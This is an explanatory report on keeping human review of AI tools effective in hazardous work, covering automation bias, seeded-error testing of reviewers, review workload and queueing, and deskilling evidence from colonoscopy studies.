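Human-first work finds 90% of hazards only if the person has the full time for the analysis. If managers cut that time by 15%, it finds 81%, which is less than the 85% a person finds alone with no time pressure. The gain over working alone disappears once the cut exceeds about 8%. After a 40% cut, human-first work is slightly worse than AI-first review. A manager who introduces human-first work to save a fifth of the engineers' time should therefore expect a worse analysis than before.

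### Choosing an arrangement

AI-first review quickly gives the team a full worksheet before the meeting, and Liang and Sin want engineers to spend the time saved on critical review. But if an expert takes five minutes to check each row, 200 rows take almost 17 hours, and the expert will be under pressure to go faster.

When AI-first review fails, the final analysis looks much like the AI's draft. Plant staff can count how many hazards in the final version came from people. A count near zero means either that the AI missed very little or that people stopped looking. To find out which, someone who has not read the draft could analyse one section of the plant.

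In human-first work, the team writes down its local knowledge before the AI can influence it. Siddique cites a tool that works this way, suggesting further causes for a fault tree that an engineer is building. The permit office could ask two permit writers how they prepare a plan, and only then ask the AI what else would have to be true for the plan to be safe. The writers would probably mention the walk, and the AI's answer might include the question of how anyone knows that the drawings are right.

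When a team lists hazards first and an AI then adds to the list, the team may gradually put less effort into its own list because it expects the AI to fill the gaps. A plant can check for this by saving each list before giving it to the AI and seeing whether the lists get shorter over the months. It should also check whether the AI suggests anything outside the team's categories, because a model given the team's list may only produce variations on it.

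Of the options in the table, separate analyses take the most work but are least affected by time pressure. They also make it possible to estimate roughly how many hazards both the team and the AI missed. Suppose the team finds 40 hazards and the AI finds 30 valid ones, 24 of which are also on the team's list. The AI found 24 of the team's 40, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all hazards, then the total is 30 divided by 0.6, or 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about 4 are still missing.

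This estimate is too optimistic if both sides tend to overlook the same things, for example because they worked from the same incorrect drawing. Their agreement then looks like confirmation. When merging the lists, the lead analyst may also wrongly drop a hazard because only one person raised it. Software cannot yet reliably match the lists. Tetteh and colleagues found that matching by words gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching by meaning, because the analyses worded similar items differently.

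Analysts who use AI only for formatting keep it out of the search for hazards. Kenexis' *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models* reports that senior staff spend much of a traditional study in meetings and on manual documentation, a burden that this use of AI could relieve. Siddique estimates that AI could save 30% of the time spent on such supporting work while lowering quality by only about 1 percentage point.

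That estimate requires a clear line between formatting and analysis. An engineer might say in a meeting that the operator may not reach a valve in time, and the AI might summarize this as "operator closes valve", recording a safeguard that the engineer had doubted. The engineers who spoke in the meeting are the best people to catch this, so they should check the finished worksheet against their own notes.

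For most plants, the best default seems to be for people to do their own analysis before using AI, with time set aside for it. Separate analyses are worth the effort for sections of a plant where an accident could kill many people.

### Qualifying the workflow or the tool

Siddique argues that qualifying the tool is not enough, because qualification tests whether its output is correct and whether people can catch the errors. An error-free list of hazards can still do harm by drawing attention away from the hazards it omits. A worksheet produced through days of independent thought may also look identical to one produced in an afternoon of light editing. He wants assessors to ask which arrangement the team used, whether the AI is good enough for that arrangement, and where each safety claim came from.

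Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, also thinks it is a mistake to test the tool alone, but he expects people and AI together to do better than the test suggests. He is responding to *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, which concluded that current models are far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work. Radpour answers that even a mediocre AI helps if it notices what people miss. If a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 60%, he calculates that together they miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%.

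This is Siddique's formula without the shadow. The two differ on what share of the hazards missed by the AI a person will still find. The share is 80% in Radpour's example, the same as for a person working alone, and about 9% in Siddique's. With Radpour's figures, the AI does more good than harm as long as the person still finds at least half of the hazards it missed. Evidence on automation bias suggests that people search less well when they rely on a machine's answer, but it does not show whether a particular team would still find half.

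Radpour recognises that the gain depends on people and AI making different errors, and that uncritical deference to AI is the most dangerous case. He envisions an AI that audits human work, which is close to Siddique's human-first arrangement, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. His figures are also projections. He cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, but doctors often learn later whether a diagnosis was right, while a safety team may never learn about a hazard it missed, or may learn only from an accident.

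There is a good argument for using AI as a source of ideas. A language model does not tire during a long HAZOP, and a worksheet from Llama cost about one cent in Lee and colleagues' test. Even a wrong suggestion can help if it reveals an omission in the plant description. Radpour considers false alarms a minor problem compared with a missed hazard. That is reasonable when there are only a few, but when most suggestions are invalid, checking them takes time the team could have spent looking for hazards.

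Regardless of his numbers, Siddique is right that the combination of people and AI needs its own assessment, because only testing them together can show what a reviewer still finds after reading the AI's list. But his break-even formula also includes the AI's own score, so a plant that qualifies its workflow still has to test the AI alone. That test also takes less work to repeat when the supplier changes the model.

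A plant could test its workflow on a section where past incidents have revealed hazards. Two comparable teams would analyse the section as it was before those incidents, one with the AI and one without. The incidents should be unpublished, because published ones may be in the model's training data. A single trial will rarely be conclusive. If one team found 34 of 40 known hazards and the other found 27, the difference could still be due to chance.

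In the meantime, the plant can record who suggested each hazard and whether that person had already seen the AI's list. Recording this information during the analysis takes almost no effort, but nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

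## Testing whether human reviewers catch the AI's errors

Most frameworks rely on a person to catch the AI's errors. At the permit office, two reviewers do this. Before the AI arrived, they missed 1 in 10 of the wrong plans that reached them. The plant still assumes this rate, although nobody has measured it since. The reviewers now read drafts from a tool that copies the drawings faithfully and is nearly always right, and people tend to check the output of such tools poorly.

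### Wrong answers and missing ones

Suppose the drawing shows valve 41, the draft says valve 14, and the reviewer signs the draft. Psychologists call accepting something wrong in this way an error of commission. If a contractor has added a branch pipe that needs a sixth valve, but the draft lists only five, a reviewer who checks those five and signs has made an error of omission.

The missing valve is harder to find because there is nothing on the page to check. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on nuclear safety review, warns that reviewers may come to treat the absence of a warning from a tool as evidence that nothing is wrong. For example, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that in breast screening, incorrect prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had found without it.

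Automation bias is closely related to complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less the longer it works well. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) credits the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey with showing that both result from how people divide their attention. Checking a reliable tool rarely turns up an error, so people attend to other things.

Rare errors are hard for reviewers to catch. Each reviewer at the permit office handles 45 permits a day and gets a wrong drawing about once every four or five working days. Signing without looking gives the right result for 199 permits out of 200, and the reviewer learns of the other one only if a fitter finds pressure in the line. Stein calls the result learned carelessness, and expects the worst failures of a 95% accurate tool to come after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

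Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because before the AI was introduced, each reviewer saw a wrong plan only about once in 67 working days and still caught nine in ten. But at that time the file also held the writer's notes from the walk, so the reviewer could compare the plan with them.

### Experiments with professionals

Most of the good evidence comes from medicine, because researchers can give doctors the same cases with either sound advice or advice that contains deliberate errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described the design of one such randomised trial in *Trust or Verify?*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results for 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could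 consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six pieces of advice contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

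In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians worked in a mock ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher, and a screen that recommended drug doses. The physicians examined the patient and chose their own doses before they saw the recommendation. The recommendation was unsafe in two of six cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of the consultations, an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses.

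| Task | Measure | Comparison | With wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases, 44 physicians | Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% with all advice sound | 73.3% with half of the advice wrong |
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | Correct ratings | 79.7% with correct advice | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | Correct ratings | 82.3% with correct advice | 45.5% |
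| Mock intensive care, 38 physicians | Recommendations the physician would stop | 29% of safe ones | 83% of unsafe ones |
| Simulated consultations, 13 family doctors | First diagnosis agrees with the AI's wrong one | 38.8% when the doctor could not see it | 55.8% when the doctor could see it |

The last comparison was not statistically significant, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The intensive-care physicians did much better than the radiologists, possibly because they had committed to a dose first, had no time pressure, or faced unsafe doses that were deliberately extreme. They stopped the unsafe recommendation or asked for a senior colleague in 92% of cases, but they would also have stopped more than a quarter of the safe recommendations.

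Much less evidence comes from control rooms. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024) found that an AI support system improved performance and reduced mental workload, but operators might understand the state of the plant less well as they came to depend on the AI's guidance.

Some researchers doubt the effect is as strong as these figures suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers or tasks outside the participants' own jobs. Experts doing familiar work showed much weaker bias or none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reported an experiment in which West Point cadets and members of the public did an identification task. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment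 covered only errors of commission, so its results don't apply to the missing valve.

For the permit office, the main weakness of the medical experiments is that the AI's advice was wrong in 30% to 50% of cases, compared with 0.5% at the office. Participants who see an error every few minutes have good reason to stay suspicious, yet those in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) increasingly over-relied on the AI as they used it. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did, which is good for patients but means that reviewers encounter mistakes less often.

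### Explanations, training and deciding first

In two studies, explanations or transparency did not significantly protect people from an AI's wrong advice. In a randomised study across 13 American states that Stein summarises, systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested an aid that recommended manoeuvres. People followed its wrong advice 60.6% of the time when the system was transparent and 51.3% when it was not, which was also not a significant difference.

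The best result for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists each reviewed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked without AI. Radiologists who got a ranked list of five diagnoses followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw the reasoning. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps physicians spot errors, but their figures only partly support this, because radiologists who saw a diagnosis without reasoning followed wrong ones about as rarely, at 25% to 31%.

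*Trusting the Tool* (2026) proposes a rule to explain the mixed findings, which is that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A radiologist can compare each step of an explanation with the scan. At the permit office, the assistant's explanation would cite the drawing, and checking that properly means going out to the pipe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when the correction took extra effort.

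Training has some value, though the 20-hour course did not protect the physicians in Pakistan. They had all taken it, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. Stein reports that aviation training works better when instructors stage automation failures than when they only warn that failures are possible. Warnings may change only what people say they would do. In one set of simulator studies, pilots said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, then did so. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which calls for overseers to be able to remain aware of automation bias, is closer to a warning than to practice with staged failures.

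Making people decide before they see the AI's answer looks more promising. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. Festor and colleagues used this order in their mock ward, but they had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. Prompts that slow people down may also help. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from the AI that made users reflect also made them better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice.

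*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by the researchers behind the trial in Pakistan, tested a different kind of prompt. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again wrong in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. A hospital could copy this cheaply. The permit office should be wary of it, because if all three models read the same wrong drawing, the light would still be green.

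### When a review counts as a safeguard

Chemical engineers have a method for deciding how much credit a check deserves. In layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), they take one accident scenario at a time, start with how often the initial fault occurs, and multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop it:

f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …

Here f₀ is the frequency of the initial fault and each p is one safeguard's probability of failure. A safeguard belongs in the formula only if it can stop that scenario, does not depend on the initial fault or on another safeguard in the formula, and leaves enough evidence for someone to audit it. Analysts commonly assume that a well-designed human check fails 1 time in 10.

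In the permit office, the fault is a plan based on a wrong drawing, which occurs 112.5 times a year. With the usual credit for review, about 11 of those plans reach the fitters each year. But a reviewer who has only the AI's draft and the same wrong drawing cannot catch the error, because the draft matches the drawing. In that case p should be 1, which gives the review no credit.

The same review can earn full credit in a different scenario. If the assistant misreads a correct drawing, a reviewer who compares the two is likely to notice. Suppose the assistant misread 1 drawing in 100, and tests showed that reviewers missed 1 misreading in 10. Missed misreadings would then make about 1 permit in 1,000 wrong. The drawing itself is wrong in another 5 jobs in 1,000, so the real rate would be about 6 in 1,000. The plant might overlook those 5 if it only multiplied the two rates, because neither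 rate covers wrong drawings.

To qualify for the drawing scenario, a reviewer needs information from a source other than the drawing, such as a walk along the pipework or recent photographs of it. The reviewer should also decide which valves to lock before opening the draft. Stein recommends this for AI conclusions that matter for safety, and accepts that it takes too many resources to do for everything.

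### Adding a second reviewer

A plant that distrusts one reviewer will be tempted to add another and multiply again. The multiplication needs the probability that the second reviewer misses an error which the first has already missed:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

Suppose each reviewer, working alone, misses 40% of wrong plans. If their misses are unrelated, 16% of wrong plans get past both, and more do if the misses share a cause. Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make errors, has a rule of thumb for high dependence between two people. If the first fails, the second fails with probability (1 + p)/2, where p is the second person's probability of failing when working alone. With p at 0.4, that is 0.7, so 28% of wrong plans get past both reviewers. If the reviewers depend entirely on the same drawing and the same memories of the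 plant, 40% get past both, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

Nobody can say with confidence which of these applies to two people reading an AI's draft. NRC lists dependency and errors of commission among the key gaps in the data for human reliability analysis. Stein cites experiments in which teams responded no better than individuals to problems the automation had failed to flag, and suggests that each reviewer may assume someone else has checked. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but having to follow a procedure did not give the same protection.

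### Running a seeded-error test

The plant can test its reviewers by placing known errors in their work and counting how many they find. Stein recommends periodic blind tests of this kind but does not say how to run one. The medical trials used the same idea with invented patients. In live hazardous work, it is hard to make the test realistic without hurting anyone.

The test errors should resemble the ones plant staff fear. The permit office has an archive of drawing mismatches that writers found on their walks, so it can take the old version of a since-corrected drawing, have the assistant draft a plan from it, and send both to review. The reviewers have everything they would normally have, including earlier permits for the same line and their own memory of the plant. Misread valve numbers would be easier to seed, but they would make the review look better. If the office used 25 errors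 of each type, reviewers might find 24 of the misreadings and 6 of the drawing errors. The total, 30 of 50, would hide how poorly the review catches drawing errors.

A seeded plan must never reach a fitter. The office can attach each one to an invented job with no crew and give the list of seeded permit numbers to a test controller who is not a reviewer. After review, every permit goes to the controller, who removes the seeded ones whether or not the reviewers caught them. Only one seeded plan should be in circulation at a time. If the controller cannot account for it at the end of a shift, the office stops issuing permits until somebody finds it. A hospital would use fictitious patients in a separate copy of its system, because a false entry in a real patient's record could affect treatment.

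The reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. Managers need to promise that the results will not count against individuals, or the reviewers will put their effort into spotting the tests. Seeding one wrong plan a day would produce 50 tests in ten weeks. It would also roughly triple the number of wrong plans the reviewers see, from 0.45 to 1.45 a day, which could make them more alert than usual. Seeding plans less often would reduce this problem but delay the result.

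The number of seeded errors needed depends on how precise the estimated miss rate has to be. The table assumes that reviewers miss 40% of the seeded errors. The 95% interval is the range of true miss rates that fit the result reasonably well.

| Seeded errors | Missed | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| 50 | 20 | 28% to 54% |
| 200 | 80 | 33% to 47% |

Ten seeded errors are enough to show that a review is very bad, but too few to show that it is good or to support a calculation. To claim with 95% confidence that reviewers miss no more than 1 in 10 errors, the office would need 29 seeded errors with no misses, or 50 with at most one miss.

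### Reading the result

Suppose the office seeds 50 drawing errors and the reviewers find 30. They have missed 40%, with an interval of about 28% to 54%, while the plant's calculations assume 10%. If the true miss rate were 10%, the office would expect about 5 misses, and the chance of 20 or more would be less than one in ten million. So the assumption is wrong, even though the exact miss rate is uncertain.

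| Miss rate | Wrong permits reaching the fitters each year |
|---|---|
| 10%, as assumed | 11 |
| 40%, as measured | 45 |
| 28% to 54%, the interval | About 30 to 60 |
| 100%, if reviewers had only the draft and the drawing | 113 |

The reviewers found 30 errors, and they must have relied on memory or old permits to do so, as the drawing could not have helped them. It would be unwise to build a safety case on this, because memory leaves no record to audit and is lost when the person retires.

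The office should next check which seeds each reviewer missed. One reviewer might have found 22 of 25 and the other 8 of 25, so the average would describe neither. The interval would then be too narrow, because it treats all 50 seeds as separate trials of one process. If both reviewers see the same 50 seeds without conferring, the office can also measure how far their misses overlap. If each misses 20, about 8 of those would overlap by chance. If 14 overlap, adding the second reviewer cuts the miss rate from 40% to 28%, rather than to the 16% expected if their misses were independent.

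A single test shows only how the review worked that season. Stein notes that the quality of oversight when a tool arrives may not predict its quality two years later, and treats falling detection rates as an early warning. Small tests can detect only large changes, though. If the office restored the walk notes and the miss rate fell from 40% to 20%, a second test with 50 seeds would have only about a 60% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement. Pooling results from several rounds would raise that chance.

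### Override rates

Many organisations try to monitor human oversight with less effort by counting how often reviewers reject or change the AI's output. A low override rate does not by itself show whether oversight is working, so people find it reassuring or alarming depending on whether they trust the AI.

The number of drafts a reviewer rejects doesn't show whether they catch the AI's errors. If 5 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject 5, but so would one who rejected 5 good drafts over formatting and passed all the bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines good reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Measuring that requires both the share of incorrect advice that reviewers reject and the share of correct advice they reject. In the mock ward, physicians would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations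 and 29% of safe ones.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists an acceptance rate higher than the system's accuracy as one sign of excessive reliance. If the permit reviewers accepted 99.9% of drafts and only 99.5% were right, they must have accepted some wrong ones. But the plant would need to know the system's true accuracy to use this test, and it can't know that if its drawings contain errors it hasn't found.

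The office would not have found its problem by counting overrides. In a month of 21 working days, reviewers who caught nine in ten wrong plans would reject about 8 or 9 of 1,890 permits because the plan was wrong, while reviewers who caught six in ten would reject about 6. The count ordinarily varies by that much from month to month. A falling override rate is still worth investigating, but it could mean either that reviewers have stopped looking or that someone has been correcting the drawings, so fewer plans are wrong.

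### AI as an added check

Radpour's case for AI in hazard analysis reverses the roles assumed so far, treating the person as the source of errors and the AI as the safeguard. He would judge AI by how much it adds to the work of people, who get tired, overlook what they are not looking for, and come to accept small irregularities as normal. By his arithmetic, the gain is largest when they are tired: on a night shift, someone who finds only half of the hazards would miss 15% instead of 50% with help from an AI that finds 70%.

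Some results support him. In a study by Cusacovich and colleagues, family doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, AI support raised emergency specialists' results by 42.6 percentage points in subtle cases. Radpour also cites work on difficult diagnoses in which experts and software were more accurate together than either was alone, because each contributed something the other lacked.

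A person working with AI can do better than a person alone without doing better than the AI alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways for clinicians to work with AI, with the AI's opinion coming either before or after their own. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both did better than conventional resources, but the combination did not reliably do better than the AI alone. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which Radpour cites in support of teaming, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together did help where people were better than the AI, which may well be true of a writer who walks the pipework.

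Radpour's arithmetic depends on people and AI missing different things, and the consultations roughly test this. When the AI was wrong, doctors who could not see its suggestion still gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 38.8% of cases. Hard cases mislead doctors and models in the same way, so some of their errors coincide even without automation bias.

The person also has to keep working as hard as before for the AI's check to bring its full benefit. Imagine that the permit office had kept its walks and 60 permits a day, and used AI only to compare each finished plan with recent photographs of the pipework. After the walks, 0.03 plans a day are still wrong. If the AI catches half of those, 0.015 reach review. But if the writers relax because a check follows, and miss 2 wrong drawings in 10 instead of 1, the number returns to 0.03. If they miss 3 in 10, it rises to 0.045, which is worse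 than without the AI. The office could find out which of these is happening by seeding errors before the AI's check and scoring the writers alone as well as the writers and AI together.

The photographs matter as much as the effort. An AI that compared the writer's plan with the drawing would miss any drawing error that the writer had missed, because the plan and the drawing would agree. It would flag a mismatch only when the writer had found an error and corrected the plan. Those flags would be useful to the drawing office, but a writer who deferred to them would put the wrong valve back in the plan.

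## Providing enough review time and keeping the skills behind it

Seeded-error tests can show that reviewers are catching fewer errors, but the plant's managers also need to know why. Reviewers may have too much to check in the time they have, or they may gradually lose the knowledge they need to recognise mistakes. Either can happen even when a review works well at first.

### More permits than minutes

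Before the AI, the permit office's two reviewers spent ten minutes on each of 60 permits a day, which took 600 of their 840 minutes, or 71%. At the same pace, 90 permits a day need 900 minutes, or 107%. The office is only an hour short each day, so the problem is easy to underestimate. If the reviewers keep to ten minutes per permit, the backlog grows by 6 permits a day and reaches 126 after a month of 21 working days, which is a day and a half of work for both reviewers.

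More likely, the reviewers speed up. They could clear all 90 permits by spending 9 minutes and 20 seconds on each, but only if they never answered the phone or stopped to ask a writer a question. To keep as much slack as they had before, they would have to cut each review to 6 minutes and 40 seconds. Suppose reviewers find the same fraction of the remaining errors in each minute of checking, and find nine in ten errors in ten minutes. In that shorter review, they would then miss 22% of errors instead of 10%. This estimate applies to errors that a reviewer can see in the draft, such as a misread valve number, but not to errors such as a wrong drawing, which more time at a desk does little to reveal.

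A manager might never see a queue, because the reviewers would have prevented it by checking less.

### Why queues grow before reviewers run out of time

Permits arrive unevenly, and some take longer to review than others. Reviewers cannot save a quiet quarter of an hour at ten o'clock for the rush at eleven. If they have plenty of slack, they clear one rush before the next begins, but with little slack the rushes run into each other. Suppose permits arrive at random, review times vary widely and both reviewers take work from the same queue. The average wait before a review starts is then

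W = S × u² / (1 − u²)

Here S is the average review time and u is the share of the reviewers' time that the work needs. As u approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

| Permits a day | Share of reviewers' time | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 71% | 10 minutes |
| 70 | 83% | 23 minutes |
| 75 | 89% | 39 minutes |
| 80 | 95% | 1 hour 38 minutes |
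| 82 | 98% | 3 hours 23 minutes |
| 90 | 107% | Keeps growing, by 6 permits a day |

Going from 60 to 80 permits a day adds a third to the work but makes the wait more than nine times as long. The waits are long-run averages, measured in working time. They would be about half as long if every review took exactly ten minutes, and longer if the assistant delivered its drafts in batches, such as twenty at the start of the day. Either way, a manager who plans to use nearly all of the reviewers' time should expect fitters to wait for permits and their supervisors to press the reviewers to hurry.

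### Output and review in software companies

The most detailed measurements of this problem come from software development. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before merging it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests each in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

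The company's total output grew to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from about 39%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting. Automated review covered 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%.

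Waiting times rose too. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human review with comments took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The delay across all pull requests fell back further because more of them bypassed this kind of review.

The company's quality figures barely moved. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo a change that turned out to be bad, declined slightly. Developers followed their AI-written changes with bug fixes somewhat more often than they did their other changes, but they also followed them with new features more often, by almost the same margin. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

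That conclusion is fair, but flat revert rates prove little else. Developers revert only errors that somebody notices, so the rate misses defects that have not yet caused trouble. The rate also falls when total output grows faster than reverts. He et al. estimate that AI use multiplied each developer's reverts by 1.4 and total pull requests by 1.8, so the number of reverts rose while the rate fell. At the permit office, the nearest equivalent of a revert is a permit withdrawn after issue. If the number of wrong permits rose from 11 a year to 45, they would still be only 1 in 500, and the office would hear only about those that a fitter noticed.

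Other studies find similar patterns, though their evidence is less certain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that human review tended to decline as signs of AI automation increased. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was lower than for other pull requests by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. In popular open-source projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests written by AI agents, though maintainers may have looked at some without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI received no outside review or comment. Developers with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster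 and with less scrutiny than core members did.

Software is only an analogy for hazardous work. Developers can run automatic tests on a change and often undo it quickly, so a company may sensibly let some changes through without human review. Nobody can undo opening an acid line. The permit office also requires a signature on every permit, so its review coverage would stay at 100% however superficial the reviews became. Its managers would have to look for the equivalent of silent approvals, such as permits that a reviewer signs within two minutes without asking the writer anything.

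### Bainbridge's argument about skill

Extra time does not help reviewers who no longer know what to look for. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained how automation causes this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it cannot handle something. Taking over is harder than the routine work the system now does, and the operator gets little practice at it.

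Bainbridge argued that manual skills fade when people stop using them, that people remember knowledge best when they use it often, and that they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator who has been controlling the plant knows its current state, while one who has only been watching has to work it out, often in a hurry. She also warned that the first automated plants depended on operators who had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation of operators would not have this experience. The most reliable systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators would have the fewest chances to intervene.

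Suppose both reviewers at the permit office used to write permits, and catch some errors in the drawings because they remember how the pipes run. That memory becomes less useful with each change to the pipework since they last walked the site, and a permit writer who joins after the AI is introduced may never learn how the pipes run. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls this second problem "never-skilling".

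Air traffic controllers describe much of what Bainbridge predicted. Cindy Hendrikse, who used to work in air traffic services in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in several countries for her doctorate and summarised the results on allAfrica. They reported complacency, over-reliance on automation and fading manual skills, and said that automation failures added to their workload. So when automation fails, controllers may have more work to do and weaker manual skills to do it with. These findings are based on controllers' impressions rather than tests of their skill.

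### The colonoscopy studies

Colonoscopy provides some of the few direct measurements of skill after people start using AI. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and an AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025). The centres introduced AI in late 2021 but used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after the introduction.

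In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In examinations done with AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was not significantly different from the original 28.4%.

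The study was observational, with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. Since the same 19 doctors did nearly twice as many examinations, workload might explain part of the drop, in which case the results would partly reflect a lack of time. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they were highest initially, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

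Even if the AI did cause the drop, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have been paying less attention. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish deferring to a wrong suggestion from "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less and turn their attention to other work. They consider skill reallocation harmless unless the organisation fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to the letters, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating and cite aviation research from 2016 as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual skills.

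Later studies found no such loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years and analysed 4,712 matched examinations. Doctors' detection without AI did not decline, and those who had been good at finding adenomas before AI kept improving. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring, but noted that some of the researchers had developed the AI system and that the study included no beginners.

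*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway with 13 endoscopists and 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before AI, 31.5% with it and 30.0% after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors found more with the AI, but neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse afterwards than before.

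This trial does not refute the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after the AI was removed, when any lapse in attention might have passed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Inexperienced doctors also had up to two years to improve, which could have hidden a loss. Among experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, but given the statistical uncertainty, the true rate could be as low as about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so a decline in finding smaller ones would not show up.

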